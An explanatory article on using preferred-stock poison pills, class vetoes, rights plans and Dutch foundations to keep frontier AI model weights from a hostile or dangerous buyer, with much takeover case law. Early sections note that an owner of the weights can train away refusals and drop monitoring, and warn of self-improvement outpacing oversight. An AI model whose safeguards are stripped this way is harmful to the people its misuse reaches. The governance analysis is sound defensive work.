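# Preferred stock as a poison pill: could takeover defences keep frontier AI model weights from an unwanted buyer?

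## What would it mean for someone to acquire a frontier AI model?

A poison pill is a device that makes a company prohibitively expensive, or legally impossible, to buy without its board's agreement. Companies often build one from preferred stock, a class of shares whose special rights over payments, votes or consent are set out in the company's charter. Corporate lawyers developed these defences for ordinary businesses, but the developers of frontier AI models (the most capable AI systems of their day) are also companies with shareholders who might sell. A buyer who gained control of a developer would gain control of its models. The idea is to use the same devices to keep a model from a buyer who would misuse it or quickly make it much more powerful.

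### What the buyer gets

An AI model of the kind behind Claude or ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights in two stages. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The finished weights are stored in files that take enormous amounts of computing to produce but very little to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

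Someone who copied only the model's files would have the model as it stood that day. A buyer of the company would also get the engineers who know why the last training run went wrong, the unpublished training methods, the unfinished successor model, and the contracts for computing power. The company remains the same legal person when its shares change hands, so its contracts and employees generally stay with it. However, some contracts let the other side leave on a change of control, when a new party gains the power to direct the company, and staff who dislike the new owner can resign.

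The buyer also gains the power to rewrite the safeguards, and the existing protections are aimed at thieves rather than buyers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Eleven of the twelve include measures to secure the weights against theft. Anthropic's policy at the time listed potential attackers, from hacktivists and organised criminals to corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. A California law, SB 53, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". A lawful purchaser of the company is not among the attackers Anthropic listed, and if the purchaser's own directors approve a transfer of the weights, that transfer is presumably authorised.

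### Shares, boards and offers

A company's shareholders own it and elect its board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Whoever controls most of the votes can therefore eventually choose the board and, through it, decide what happens to the model weights.

A buyer on good terms with the board will usually propose a merger. The two companies sign an agreement to fold the target into the buyer or make it a subsidiary, and the target's shareholders vote on it. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code requires approval by a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. This is a higher bar than a majority of the votes cast, because unvoted shares count against the deal. If a company has 100 million voting shares, 70 million are represented at the meeting and 45 million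 vote in favour, the merger fails because it needs more than 50 million, even though nearly two thirds of the shares represented supported it.

If the board will not negotiate, the buyer can make a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these offers, notes in its *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) that the bidder "can go directly to security holders of the target company". According to the entry for *tender offer* in the SEC's glossary for investors, the offer stays open for a limited time, usually at a price above the market's, and every holder of that class of shares gets the same price and decides alone. The bidder can also set a minimum number of shares. If it asks for at least five million and holders tender only four million, it need not buy any.

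The board does not vote on a tender offer. A bidder who acquires most of the shares can replace the directors and then, with a friendlier board, complete a merger to acquire the remaining shares. An attempt to gain control against the board's wishes is called a hostile bid, and a tender offer is the classic way to make one.

Tender offers pose a problem for AI developers because shareholders can accept them without considering what the bidder will do with the model. A pension fund offered well above the market price, for example, only has to judge whether the price is good. If the bidder then does something terrible with the model, most of the harm will fall on people who never held a share. Shareholders voting on a merger can also ignore the buyer's plans, but the board at least has to look at the buyer first.

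### A buyer who would misuse the model

Developers' safety policies give a fair idea of what misuse could involve. METR found three dangers that recur across them: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The thresholds are fairly concrete. One of Anthropic's is a model's ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

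Developers restrict such abilities by training the model to decline harmful requests and by monitoring its outputs. METR notes that these safeguards work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights, and the coding company Magic makes the same point in its policy. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without monitoring. An acquisition formally satisfies METR's condition, since the developer keeps the weights, but the buyer now controls the developer.

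Frontier developers are so expensive that the realistic bidders are very large companies, state investment funds and a few extremely rich people with backers, not terrorist groups. None of these bidders would be buying a developer to learn how to make a pathogen. It is probably more plausible that they would use the model for offensive cyber operations on behalf of a government, or trim its safeguards to save money, after which somebody else would use it to do harm. That makes the danger harder to spot in advance, because a bidder who will later trim the safeguards looks much like any other bidder and may not yet have decided to do so.

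### A buyer with far more computing power

Even a well-meaning buyer could also worry people if it owned many more data centres than the developer. The extra computing power would let it do three things with the model.

A buyer with larger data centres could run more copies of the model, and let each one work for longer, without changing its weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies already use their models with something like 10,000 times the computing available to the public, and so can do much more with the same model. The figure is rough, but there is little doubt that the companies use more computing than the public can. Such a buyer could widen that gap further.

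A buyer could train the model further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 on three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. So a good deal of ability can come from what a developer does after pretraining, and a buyer could continue that work. The scores do not show how much of the gain came from more computing and how much from better methods.

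Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has a similar limit. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But these models arrived at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, and Epoch AI could not separate these causes. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none.

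Finally, the buyer could speed up research on the next model. Researchers have ideas, but they need computers to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Under that formula, a buyer that gave the same researchers ten times the computing power would speed up their progress by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. If AI models do part of the research, the extra computers can also supply extra labour, and a tenfold rise in both would make progress ten times as fast. That is an upper limit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that a team of ten does not get ten times as much valuable work done as one person, and that each new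 improvement is harder to find than the last. The formula may also fail this far beyond the data.

Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range, according to Mowshowitz, of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

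METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy them more computers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, research computing has contributed more to the speed-up than METR's figure implies, and a buyer who brings a lot of it is a bigger concern.

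Computing power may no longer be what matters most. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Kaplan, according to Radar Digital, attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. This weakens the case that a rich buyer could get ahead just by adding computing power, but it also gives such a buyer a better reason to want the company, whose algorithms it lacks. Some algorithms are also more useful to a developer with more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer short of computers could therefore have methods whose full value only a bigger company would discover.

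A fairer objection is that the developer could rent more computers without selling itself. The acquisition adds only the computing power that the buyer can supply beyond what the developer would have found anyway. That addition might be modest for a developer that already has large computing contracts, but it could be very large for one that has run out of money.

Fast progress could be dangerous even under a well-meaning owner, because a model's abilities may outgrow people's capacity to check what it is doing, especially once models do most of the work of building their successors. Kaplan writes that, given how uncertain alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) still is, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A change of owner could make this happen sooner, before anyone had prepared for it.

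Directors weighing a bid would find it easier to assess whether a buyer has too much computing power than whether it has bad intentions, because they could at least estimate the size of its data centres but have no comparable way to measure its motives. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Anthropic tracks how it divides up its own computing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

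### How weights can change hands

An acquisition is only one way for weights to end up with somebody new. There are at least seven:

- Purchase of shares, through a tender offer or private deals with large holders, until the buyer controls the company that holds the weights.
- Merger, in which the whole company passes to the buyer after a shareholder vote.
- Sale of assets. The company sells the weights, perhaps along with the code and the team, and its shareholders keep their shares in what is left.
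- Licence, where the company keeps the weights but allows someone else to run a copy.
- Insolvency, in which the company cannot pay its debts and what it owns goes to satisfy its creditors.
- Government order, under which a state compels the company to hand over the weights or let officials use them.
- Theft, by an outsider or an employee who copies the files.

A takeover defence can block only some of the ways to acquire a frontier AI model. Share rights do nothing to prevent theft. Lawyers designed takeover defences for share purchases and mergers, where the buyer needs the shares or their votes, and holders of preferred stock with a veto over mergers can refuse consent. Asset sales and licences are acts of the company itself, so a defence would cover them only if its drafters had included them. In an insolvency or under a government order, the person deciding may not answer to the shareholders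 at all.

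## How does preferred stock block a takeover?

Two different devices are called poison pills. A class veto lets the holders of one class of preferred stock refuse a merger, so the common shareholders (the ordinary owners) cannot approve it alone. A rights plan makes a takeover more expensive. Once a bidder's stake passes a set size, every other shareholder may buy new shares at a discount, which reduces the percentage of the company the bidder owns. Newspaper reports of a listed company adopting a poison pill nearly always refer to a rights plan. Class vetoes are more common in start-ups, whose investors ask for them in return for funding.

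### One share against a hundred million

Suppose a company has 100 million common shares and one preferred share, and its charter forbids any merger without the consent of the preferred stock, voting as a separate class. A buyer offers twice the market price, and every common shareholder votes yes. That easily passes the stockholder vote that the Delaware Code requires, but the merger still fails because the holder of the preferred share does not consent.

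The preferred share has power because its vote is counted separately. If the company had counted it with the common shares, that one vote would have made no difference. The share can have this power even if it is worth almost nothing and never pays a dividend.

Delaware law does not automatically give preferred holders the power to block a merger. The charter has to grant it, and some charters do so very plainly. The Delaware Supreme Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998) quotes an example from Avatex's charter. As long as any of its Second Series preferred stock existed, Avatex needed the consent of a majority of those shares for a merger "with or into any other corporation", with a few exceptions.

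A veto over mergers would not stop a bidder from making a tender offer for the common stock, buying 60 million of the 100 million shares and electing a new board. The veto would still prevent the bidder from merging the company into its own business or forcing the remaining shareholders to sell. That was a serious problem for many corporate raiders of the 1980s, who planned to pay for the purchase out of the target's own assets. It might not matter to a bidder who mainly wanted an AI developer's weights, because the new board would control them. To prevent that, the preferred stock would also need other rights, such as the power to elect some of the directors or to refuse a transfer of the weights.

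### How a board creates the preferred stock

Shareholders normally vote on changes to a company's charter, which makes it hard to add a veto quickly. Blank-check preferred stock avoids this delay because shareholders vote once, in advance, for a charter that authorises a number of preferred shares and lets the board set the terms later. To issue some of these shares, the board passes a resolution setting out their dividends, votes and vetoes. It then files a certificate of designations with the state, which makes those terms part of the charter. Directors can agree all the terms in one evening, as the board of the mining company Asarco did on Easter Sunday 1985, when it feared a takeover by the Australian investor Robert Holmes à Court.

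Shareholders may not realise what they are authorising. In 1970, Asarco's shareholders approved 10 million blank-check shares after management said it wanted more flexibility in financing acquisitions. Fifteen years later, the board used this power against a bidder. In *Asarco Inc. v. Court*, a federal ruling under New Jersey law, Debevoise (1985) accepted takeover defence as a use of the power. He thought that nobody had takeover defence in mind in 1970, but that the shareholders had granted a power broad enough to include it.

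It also matters who receives the shares. In *Telvest v. Olsen*, a 1979 Delaware case recounted by Debevoise, the board of Outdoor Sports Industries gave its common shareholders one new preferred share for every ten common shares they held. A merger with anyone who owned 20 per cent or more of the company would then have needed the approval of 80 per cent of the preferred. The same people held both kinds of stock in the same proportions, so the new shares gave no new people a vote, but they let holders of just over a fifth of the shares block a deal that a majority could previously have approved. The court ruled that the board had in effect rewritten the common stock's voting rights, which it had no authority to do.

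Issuing the stock to a separate holder avoids that objection, but a court can still examine the board's purpose. Reder, Schwartz and Murphy (2011) describe a case in which a Delaware judge stripped preferred stock of a class vote because the directors had granted the vote to keep the majority from electing a new board. A veto that the founders put in the charter before any investor buys shares is easier to defend in court than one that directors create after a bidder appears.

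### When a merger wipes out the veto

Common shareholders cannot delete a class veto by themselves, because section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would change its special rights for the worse. A merger can still end the veto. Section 251 allows a merger agreement to convert the target's shares into cash or shares of another company, which eliminates the preferred stock along with its rights. That section gives preferred holders no separate vote on the merger, so they have one only if the charter provides it, and Delaware judges read charters very closely.

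In 1989, Time bought about half of Warner Communications' common stock for cash and planned to acquire the rest through a merger. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries held Warner's Series B preferred stock. Warner needed the consent of two thirds of the Series B shares to "amend, alter or repeal" any part of its charter in a way that hurt their holders. The merger would replace the Series B with a new Time preferred stock, and both sides accepted, for the purposes of the case, that this would leave Chris-Craft worse off.

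Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, nevertheless decided that Chris-Craft had no vote. Allen headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. He reasoned that the harm came from converting the shares in the merger, and that the amendment to Warner's charter was only a formality that followed. He also noted that the drafters had given the Series B a vote on one narrow type of merger, so they evidently knew how to write such a clause.

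Nine years later, Avatex set up an empty company called Xetava and proposed to merge itself into it, after which Xetava would take the name Avatex. The business would stay the same, but the preferred holders would receive about 73 per cent of Xetava's common stock in place of their preferred stock. The terms of the First Series preferred were much like Warner's, except that they gave holders a vote on harmful amendments or repeals "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

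Veasey, Delaware's chief justice, held that those words decided the case for the holders. He relied particularly on "consolidation", in which two companies combine into a new one and both old charters lapse, leaving no old charter to amend. He reasoned that by mentioning consolidations, the drafters must have meant to cover transactions in which the charter disappears, and Avatex's charter was about to disappear.

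He then spelled out for future drafters what different wordings achieve:

- If the preferred holders have a vote only on an amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter, they have no class vote on a merger.
- If the clause adds "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", they have a vote on a merger that removes their charter rights and leaves them worse off.
- If the clause gives them a vote on any merger, they have exactly that.

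An AI developer that wanted to keep out a dangerous buyer would need the broadest version, one that lets holders refuse a merger even if it does them no financial harm. The holders would be objecting to the buyer's plans for a model, not to the price. The Avatex holders accepted that they would have had no vote if the merger had paid them off in cash or given them an equivalent security in the new company, so a buyer could have got past their clause by treating their investment fairly.

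### The vetoes that start-up investors ask for

Venture capital firms usually buy preferred stock, and they negotiate a list of things the company may not do without their consent. Lawyers call these protective provisions. The credit-card start-up Juniper Financial had a fairly ordinary set. It needed a class vote of its early preferred investors, who included the venture firm Benchmark, before it could

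- issue new stock ranking equal to or above theirs,
- dispose of all or substantially all of its assets,
- merge into another company, or
- increase the number of directors.

Each series of the early stock also had its own vote on anything that would materially harm its rights. A similar list in an AI developer's charter would give investors a vote on many mergers and on a sale of the whole business, including the weights. It would probably not cover a licence to run a copy of the model, because the company would still own everything it owned before.

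In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and the only willing investor was the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, which already controlled it and would receive new senior stock in return. Juniper first considered amending its charter to allow this, but realised that the early investors could use their protective provisions to block the amendment. So it arranged for an empty subsidiary to merge into Juniper, under a merger agreement that rewrote Juniper's charter. The deal would cut the early investors' share of the company from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent, and the sum they could claim ahead of the common shareholders in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

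Benchmark asked the Court of Chancery to halt the deal. Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, called one of Benchmark's arguments "appealing and rational" but refused, because Benchmark was unlikely to win. The drafters of Juniper's charter wrote it after the Avatex ruling and could have used the words Veasey had recommended, but they did not. Noble also cited an earlier case in which the court decided that a charter giving preferred holders a vote on changes made by amendment "or otherwise" did not cover mergers. Business Law Today, a magazine for company lawyers, warns that leaving out "including by merger or otherwise" can defeat all the protective provisions.

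Juniper's investors did have a vote on mergers, but only on Juniper merging *into* another company, and here another company was merging into Juniper. In many ordinary acquisitions, the buyer sets up a subsidiary that merges into the target, and the target survives with the buyer as its new owner. Time's merger with Warner worked this way. A veto worded like Juniper's could therefore fail to cover a standard takeover of an AI developer.

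Venture investors' vetoes also tend to be temporary. Their preferred stock usually converts into common stock when the company goes public, and the protective provisions end with it. A stranger can then start buying shares on the open market, and the board is more likely to consider a rights plan.

### How a rights plan works

The board starts a rights plan by giving shareholders one right for each common share they own, and it does not need their approval. At first, the rights trade with the shares, and nobody has any reason to exercise them because doing so would cost far more than it would bring in.

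That changes if one holder's stake passes a trigger. According to The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton’s Stockholder Rights Plan*, boards commonly came to set this trigger between 10 and 20 per cent. Once a bidder passes it, the rights "flip in". The bidder's own rights become void, and every other shareholder may buy the company's shares at a deep discount, typically half price. If the bidder then merges the company into itself, the rights "flip over", and their holders may buy the *bidder's* shares at a discount, at the expense of the bidder's existing shareholders.

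Before anyone crosses the trigger, the board can redeem the rights, which means cancelling all of them for a few cents each or less. A bidder therefore has a strong reason to talk to the board first.

Rights plans use preferred stock so that directors can act quickly and alone. The stock itself carries no veto. Each right usually lets its holder buy a small fraction of a preferred share, often a thousandth, with terms that make the fraction equivalent to one common share in votes, dividends and value. A company with 100 million common shares may not have another 100 million authorised and unissued, and asking shareholders to authorise them would take months and might fail. But if the company has blank-check preferred stock, it can cover 100 million rights with 100,000 preferred shares, which the board can create without a shareholder vote.

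### What the bidder loses

For example, a company might have 100 million shares at $50 each, making it worth $5 billion. A bidder buys 15 million shares for $750 million and crosses the trigger. For each of the other 85 million shares, the holder then buys two new shares for $50 in total, which is half price.

The company issues 170 million new shares and takes in 85 million × $50 = $4.25 billion in cash. It is now worth $9.25 billion, divided among 270 million shares:

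| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $5 billion | $9.25 billion |
| Total shares | 100 million | 270 million |
| Value of each share | $50 | $34.26 |
| Bidder's shares | 15 million | 15 million |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 5.6% |
| Value of the bidder's stake | $750 million | $514 million |

The bidder has lost about $236 million, nearly a third of its investment, and most of its influence. The other shareholders have gained what the bidder lost. Someone who held one old share and paid $50 now has three shares worth a total of $102.78, a gain of $2.78, and there were 85 million such shares. A shareholder who didn't buy the new shares would be left with one share worth $34.26, so almost everyone would take part.

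Control has also become more expensive. Before the trigger, the bidder needed about 35 million more shares for a majority, which would have cost $1.75 billion at the market price. Afterwards it needs about 120 million more, which would cost roughly $4.1 billion. These figures exclude any premium and assume the market values the new cash at face value.

A board might struggle to raise $4.25 billion from its shareholders at short notice. Later plans have an exchange feature, which lets the directors swap each right for a new share without anybody paying. If they did this in the example, the company would have 185 million shares and still be worth $5 billion. Each share would be worth about $27, and the bidder would have lost about $345 million. Bidders can easily work this out in advance, and boards are counting on them to stop short of the trigger.

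### Where the pill came from

Martin Lipton, a New York lawyer who defended companies against takeovers, usually gets the credit for inventing the poison pill. In an oral history for the SEC Historical Society (2013), he recalls coming up with the idea in 1982 and first calling it the "Warrant Dividend Plan". He was worried about two-stage bids, in which a bidder offered cash for just over half of a company's shares and everyone knew that the remaining holders would later have to accept something worse in a merger. In its 1985 bid for Unocal, for example, Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash at the first stage and, at the second, debt securities that Unocal's board thought were worth far less. Shareholders might sell even if they thought the first price was too low, for fear of being left with the second.

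The version that Wachtell Lipton sent to clients in June 1983 used actual preferred stock. The firm's *Takeovers* (1983) illustrates it with a company that has 10 million common shares. The company creates 400,000 preferred shares, each convertible into 25 common shares, and gives shareholders one for every 25 common shares they own. Half of the company's equity is now in the preferred. If a bidder takes control and then forces a merger, each preferred share becomes convertible into the bidder's own stock, in an amount worth at least the original tender offer price. The formula uses the bidder's share price at the merger or at conversion, whichever is lower. If the tender price was $60 and the bidder's shares fell from $40 to $30 after the merger, the bidder would owe two of its shares for each old one, instead of one and a half.

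The memo states that this preferred stock "does not contain any blocking votes". Lipton was trying to make the second stage of a bid expensive, and he deliberately left out the class veto. He also left out the flip-in at first because, according to The Lipton Archive, he doubted it was legal. Without it, a bidder could still buy control and never carry out the merger.

Bell & Howell, ENSTAR and Lenox were the first companies to use the plan. During the fight over Lenox in June 1983, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Wall Street was calling it "the poison-pill defense". Lipton disliked the name but later used it.

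The Lipton Archive is an admiring account, and Anderson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*, gives Lipton less of the credit. He used software to compare the texts of 3,500 pills and trace which lawyers had copied from which. The earliest were modest adaptations of existing warrant agreements, which are contracts giving people the right to buy shares. Several firms then reworked them for more than a decade. A rival firm, Skadden Arps, at first opposed the pill and later added what Anderson considers its essential ingredient. He thinks the turning point came when the Delaware Supreme Court approved an early version in 1985, because other firms already knew about the device and were waiting to see whether it was legal. Lipton's idea and the court's approval were probably both necessary, but the textual evidence makes it hard to believe that one person invented the modern pill.

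That Easter Sunday, Asarco's board tried another approach, which lawyers call a voting plan. Each common shareholder would receive a tenth of a preferred share for every common share. The preferred stock would ordinarily have no vote on company business. But if anyone acquired more than 20 per cent of either class, each tenth of a preferred share held by anyone else would carry five votes, while the acquirer's preferred shares would still carry none. With 49 per cent of the common stock and 10 per cent of the preferred, Holmes à Court's company would have had about 15 million of the 171 million votes, or 8.9 per cent. Even with 80 per cent of both classes, it would have had a minority of the votes.

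Debevoise stopped the plan before Asarco issued the shares. In his view, New Jersey law allowed different classes of stock to have different votes, but it did not let a board give different votes to holders of the same class. Lipton (1986), in *Supervoting Preferred*, told clients that a court had since blocked a similar stock at another company, Graphic Scanning, and that judges were hostile to defences that interfered with voting rights. A rights plan has much the same effect without changing the votes attached to any share, because it leaves the bidder owning a smaller fraction of the shares.

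### Who can switch it off

The preferred stock in the 1983 plan constrained the board as well as the bidder. Lipton's firm recommended that the company have no power to buy the stock back for at least 10 to 15 years, because the protection would end once it had that power. The firm admitted that this made most agreed takeovers harder, including a deal with a "white knight", a friendlier buyer the board might bring in to beat a hostile one. Redeemable rights solved this problem because the directors could keep the plan in place against one bidder and quickly cancel it for another.

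For an AI developer, this flexibility is also the weakness of a rights plan. The plan lets the board refuse a bid, subject to the directors' legal duties, but doesn't require it to. Lipton (2002) explains in *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux* that the pill stops a hostile tender offer only until the board redeems it, and that a bidder can get round an unwilling board by persuading shareholders to elect a new one. A bidder could stop at 14 per cent, just below the trigger, campaign for its own candidates and have them redeem the rights once they took office. It might not need the election if the existing directors liked the price.

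Neither the current directors nor their replacements can cancel a well-drafted class veto. If they sign a merger agreement and recommend it to shareholders, they still need the consent of whoever holds the preferred stock. This applies even when the buyer is a careful rival and the developer is about to run out of money.

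## How often have these defences stopped a buyer?

Rights plans have rarely kept a determined bidder out permanently. More often they have raised the price or delayed the bidder until something else changed. Most of the evidence concerns rights plans because thousands of listed companies have adopted them publicly. There is much less evidence about class vetoes, since a buyer that knows it will not get consent probably never bids.

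### Do companies with pills get fewer bids?

Malatesta and Walkling (1988), in *Poison Pill Securities*, measured how share prices moved when companies announced early pills. Shareholders suffered a small but statistically significant loss of less than 1 per cent over two days. The companies had been much less profitable than others in their industries the year before, and their managers owned unusually few of their own companies' shares, which suggests that the managers were protecting their jobs.

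However, a fall in the share price does not show that a pill keeps buyers away, because the two-day figure combines different reactions to the announcement. The price may rise if investors conclude that a bidder is coming, or fall if they conclude that the board will turn down good offers.

A few years later, Comment and Schwert (1993) used a much larger sample in *Poison or Placebo?* and found that pills did not deter takeovers. Takeovers had become rarer by then, and 87 per cent of exchange-listed companies had either a pill or the protection of a state anti-takeover law, but Comment and Schwert thought it unlikely that these defences had caused the decline. They also found that shareholders of companies with pills received higher premiums over the market price, even when only successful takeovers were counted.

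Companies that expect a bid are the most likely to adopt a pill, which makes it hard to tell what the pill itself does. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 in every 100 ordinary companies receive a bid in a given year, and that 20 in every 100 companies with a pill would have received one without it. If the pill deters half of those bidders, a researcher will see 10 bids per 100 companies in both groups and may conclude that pills do nothing. This problem affects every study that compares companies with and without pills, including studies of premiums. The usual explanation for higher premiums is that a pill helps the board bargain, but a company that several buyers want might have sold for a high price anyway.

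### Why adopting a pill early may not matter

These comparisons have a second problem, which the Harvard law professor John Coates pointed out around 2000. A board can adopt a rights plan so quickly that a bidder has to allow for one whether or not it exists yet. Coates therefore argued in *The Contestability of Corporate Control* that earlier researchers were wrong to assume that adopting a pill changes how easy a company is to take over. In effect, every company already has what later writers call a "shadow pill". Coates made an exception for a board that adopts a pill early and annoys its investors by doing so, since it may be showing bidders that it is unusually willing to fight.

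Catan (2016), in *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills*, tested this with data on more than 2,100 listed companies from 1996 to 2014. A clear-day pill is one that a board adopts when no bidder is in sight. Earlier researchers had found that companies with such pills were worth about 5 per cent less than similar companies without them, or up to 16 per cent less in some calculations. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets.

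Catan found the same association. But the value of these companies had been falling for years before they adopted the pill, and it dropped sharply in the third and second quarters before adoption. It did not fall significantly in the quarter of adoption and was stable afterwards. So it seems that falling values led boards to adopt pills, rather than pills causing values to fall.

The companies that gave up their pills provide a cleaner test of whether a pill affects a company's value. In December 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, began recommending that they withhold votes from directors who adopted or renewed a clear-day pill. More than 90 per cent of companies kept their pill until it was due to expire, and more than 70 per cent of those then let it lapse. Boards had set the expiry dates years earlier, so the timing had little to do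 with how the business was doing. Giving up the pill did not make the companies more valuable. The share of large companies with a clear-day pill fell from about 60 per cent in 2002 to under 10 per cent in 2014.

These results concern company value, not how many bidders gave up. They suggest that a listed AI developer with blank-check preferred stock would lose little by waiting for a bidder before adopting a pill. But a shadow pill helps only if the directors want to adopt it when a bidder appears.

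### Pills and staggered boards

A company's voting rules affect how quickly a bidder can replace the board and have a pill cancelled. The software company Lotus had a pill in June 1995 when IBM offered $60 a share, more than twice the market price. Lotus's shareholders could replace the whole board by signing written consents, without waiting for a meeting. The board gave in within a week and sold to IBM for $64 a share.

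Many companies had a better defence, a staggered board, in which shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year. A bidder has to win board elections at two annual meetings to get a majority. This takes at least one year and can take two, and the pill stops the bidder from buying control in the meantime.

In August 1996, US Surgical offered $18 a share for the medical device company Circon, almost 70 per cent above the market price. Circon had a staggered board and quickly added a pill with a 15 per cent trigger. One director, expecting something to turn up, advised the chief executive to wait. US Surgical won two board seats in October 1997, but before the next election it sold itself to Tyco, which did not make hostile acquisitions, and dropped the bid. Circon then sold itself to another company for 17 per cent less than US Surgical had first offered.

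Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, examined hostile bids from the late 1990s to see how common such cases were. They counted a staggered board as effective only if the bidder had no way round it, such as adding seats to the board and filling them. According to NBER's summary, *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), 61 per cent of targets with an effective staggered board stayed independent, compared with 34 per cent of other targets. No bidder in the period won the two elections it needed to take control of an effective staggered board.

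Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards reduced shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 per cent at companies that received hostile bids. Shareholders of companies that stayed independent ended up worse off than if they had accepted the bid, and any extra premium at the companies that did sell was too small to make up for that loss.

Companies with staggered boards might also have differed from the others in some other way that helped them resist. This is less of a worry than it is with pills, because most of the companies had staggered their boards before court rulings made a staggered board and a pill so powerful together, so they were not doing it to get that defence.

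An AI developer worried about one particular buyer would want to know how often that buyer won, which these percentages do not measure. Although 61 per cent of companies with the strongest ordinary defence stayed independent, 39 per cent did not. Some of those were sold to a white knight, so the unwanted bidder still failed. Circon, for example, lost its independence, but US Surgical never acquired it.

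### Twitter sells to the man it was defending against

In April 2022, Elon Musk, who had bought about 9 per cent of Twitter, offered $54.20 a share for the rest. The next day the board adopted a one-year rights plan with a 15 per cent trigger. Twitter also had a staggered board, so on paper it had the same combination of defences that defeated US Surgical.

Ten days later the directors agreed to sell Twitter to Musk for $54.20 a share. He had arranged the financing, and no better offer had appeared. The pill had kept him from buying a larger stake on the market while the board considered his bid, but it had not raised the price. When Musk tried to back out in July, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he did so in October.

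None of this means the pill was defective. Musk never had to cross the trigger, because the board agreed to sell.

### The Dutch foundation

In the Netherlands, companies often give the power to resist a bidder to a separate body. Chazen and Werdmuller (2015), in *The Dutch Poison Pill*, explain how the arrangement works:

1. The company's articles, the equivalent of an American charter, authorise a class of preference shares, as Europeans call preferred stock. The shareholders allow the board to issue them, for up to five years at a time, and often do this before the company goes public.
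2. The company sets up a foundation, or *stichting*, which has no owners or members. The company arranges the first appointments to the foundation's board, whose members often choose their own successors.
3. The company grants the foundation a call option, which is a right to buy new preference shares at a fixed low price whenever it decides that the company is under threat.
4. If a threat appears, the foundation exercises the option. It has to pay only a quarter of the shares' nominal value, a formal figure that is usually far below the market price. It borrows the money from a bank, and a fixed dividend on the preference shares covers the cost of the loan.
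5. The foundation now has about as many votes as all the ordinary shareholders together.

Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares and the foundation takes one fewer than 100 million preference shares. A bidder who has bought 60 million ordinary shares then has about 30 per cent of the votes instead of 60, and needs practically every ordinary share to get a majority. Unlike an American rights plan, the option barely changes the value of the bidder's shares, but they no longer give the bidder control.

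Foundations seldom have to exercise their options. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four that had done so in the previous 15 years, and thought the threat was normally enough. Two of the four were fighting activist shareholders who wanted to change how the company was run, not buy it. At the engineering group Stork, a court cancelled the shares because the option agreement covered only hostile bidders and corporate raiders. At the chip equipment maker ASMI, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the lower court could not review the foundation's decision in that kind of proceeding. The other two foundations faced takeover bids.

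### KPN and América Móvil

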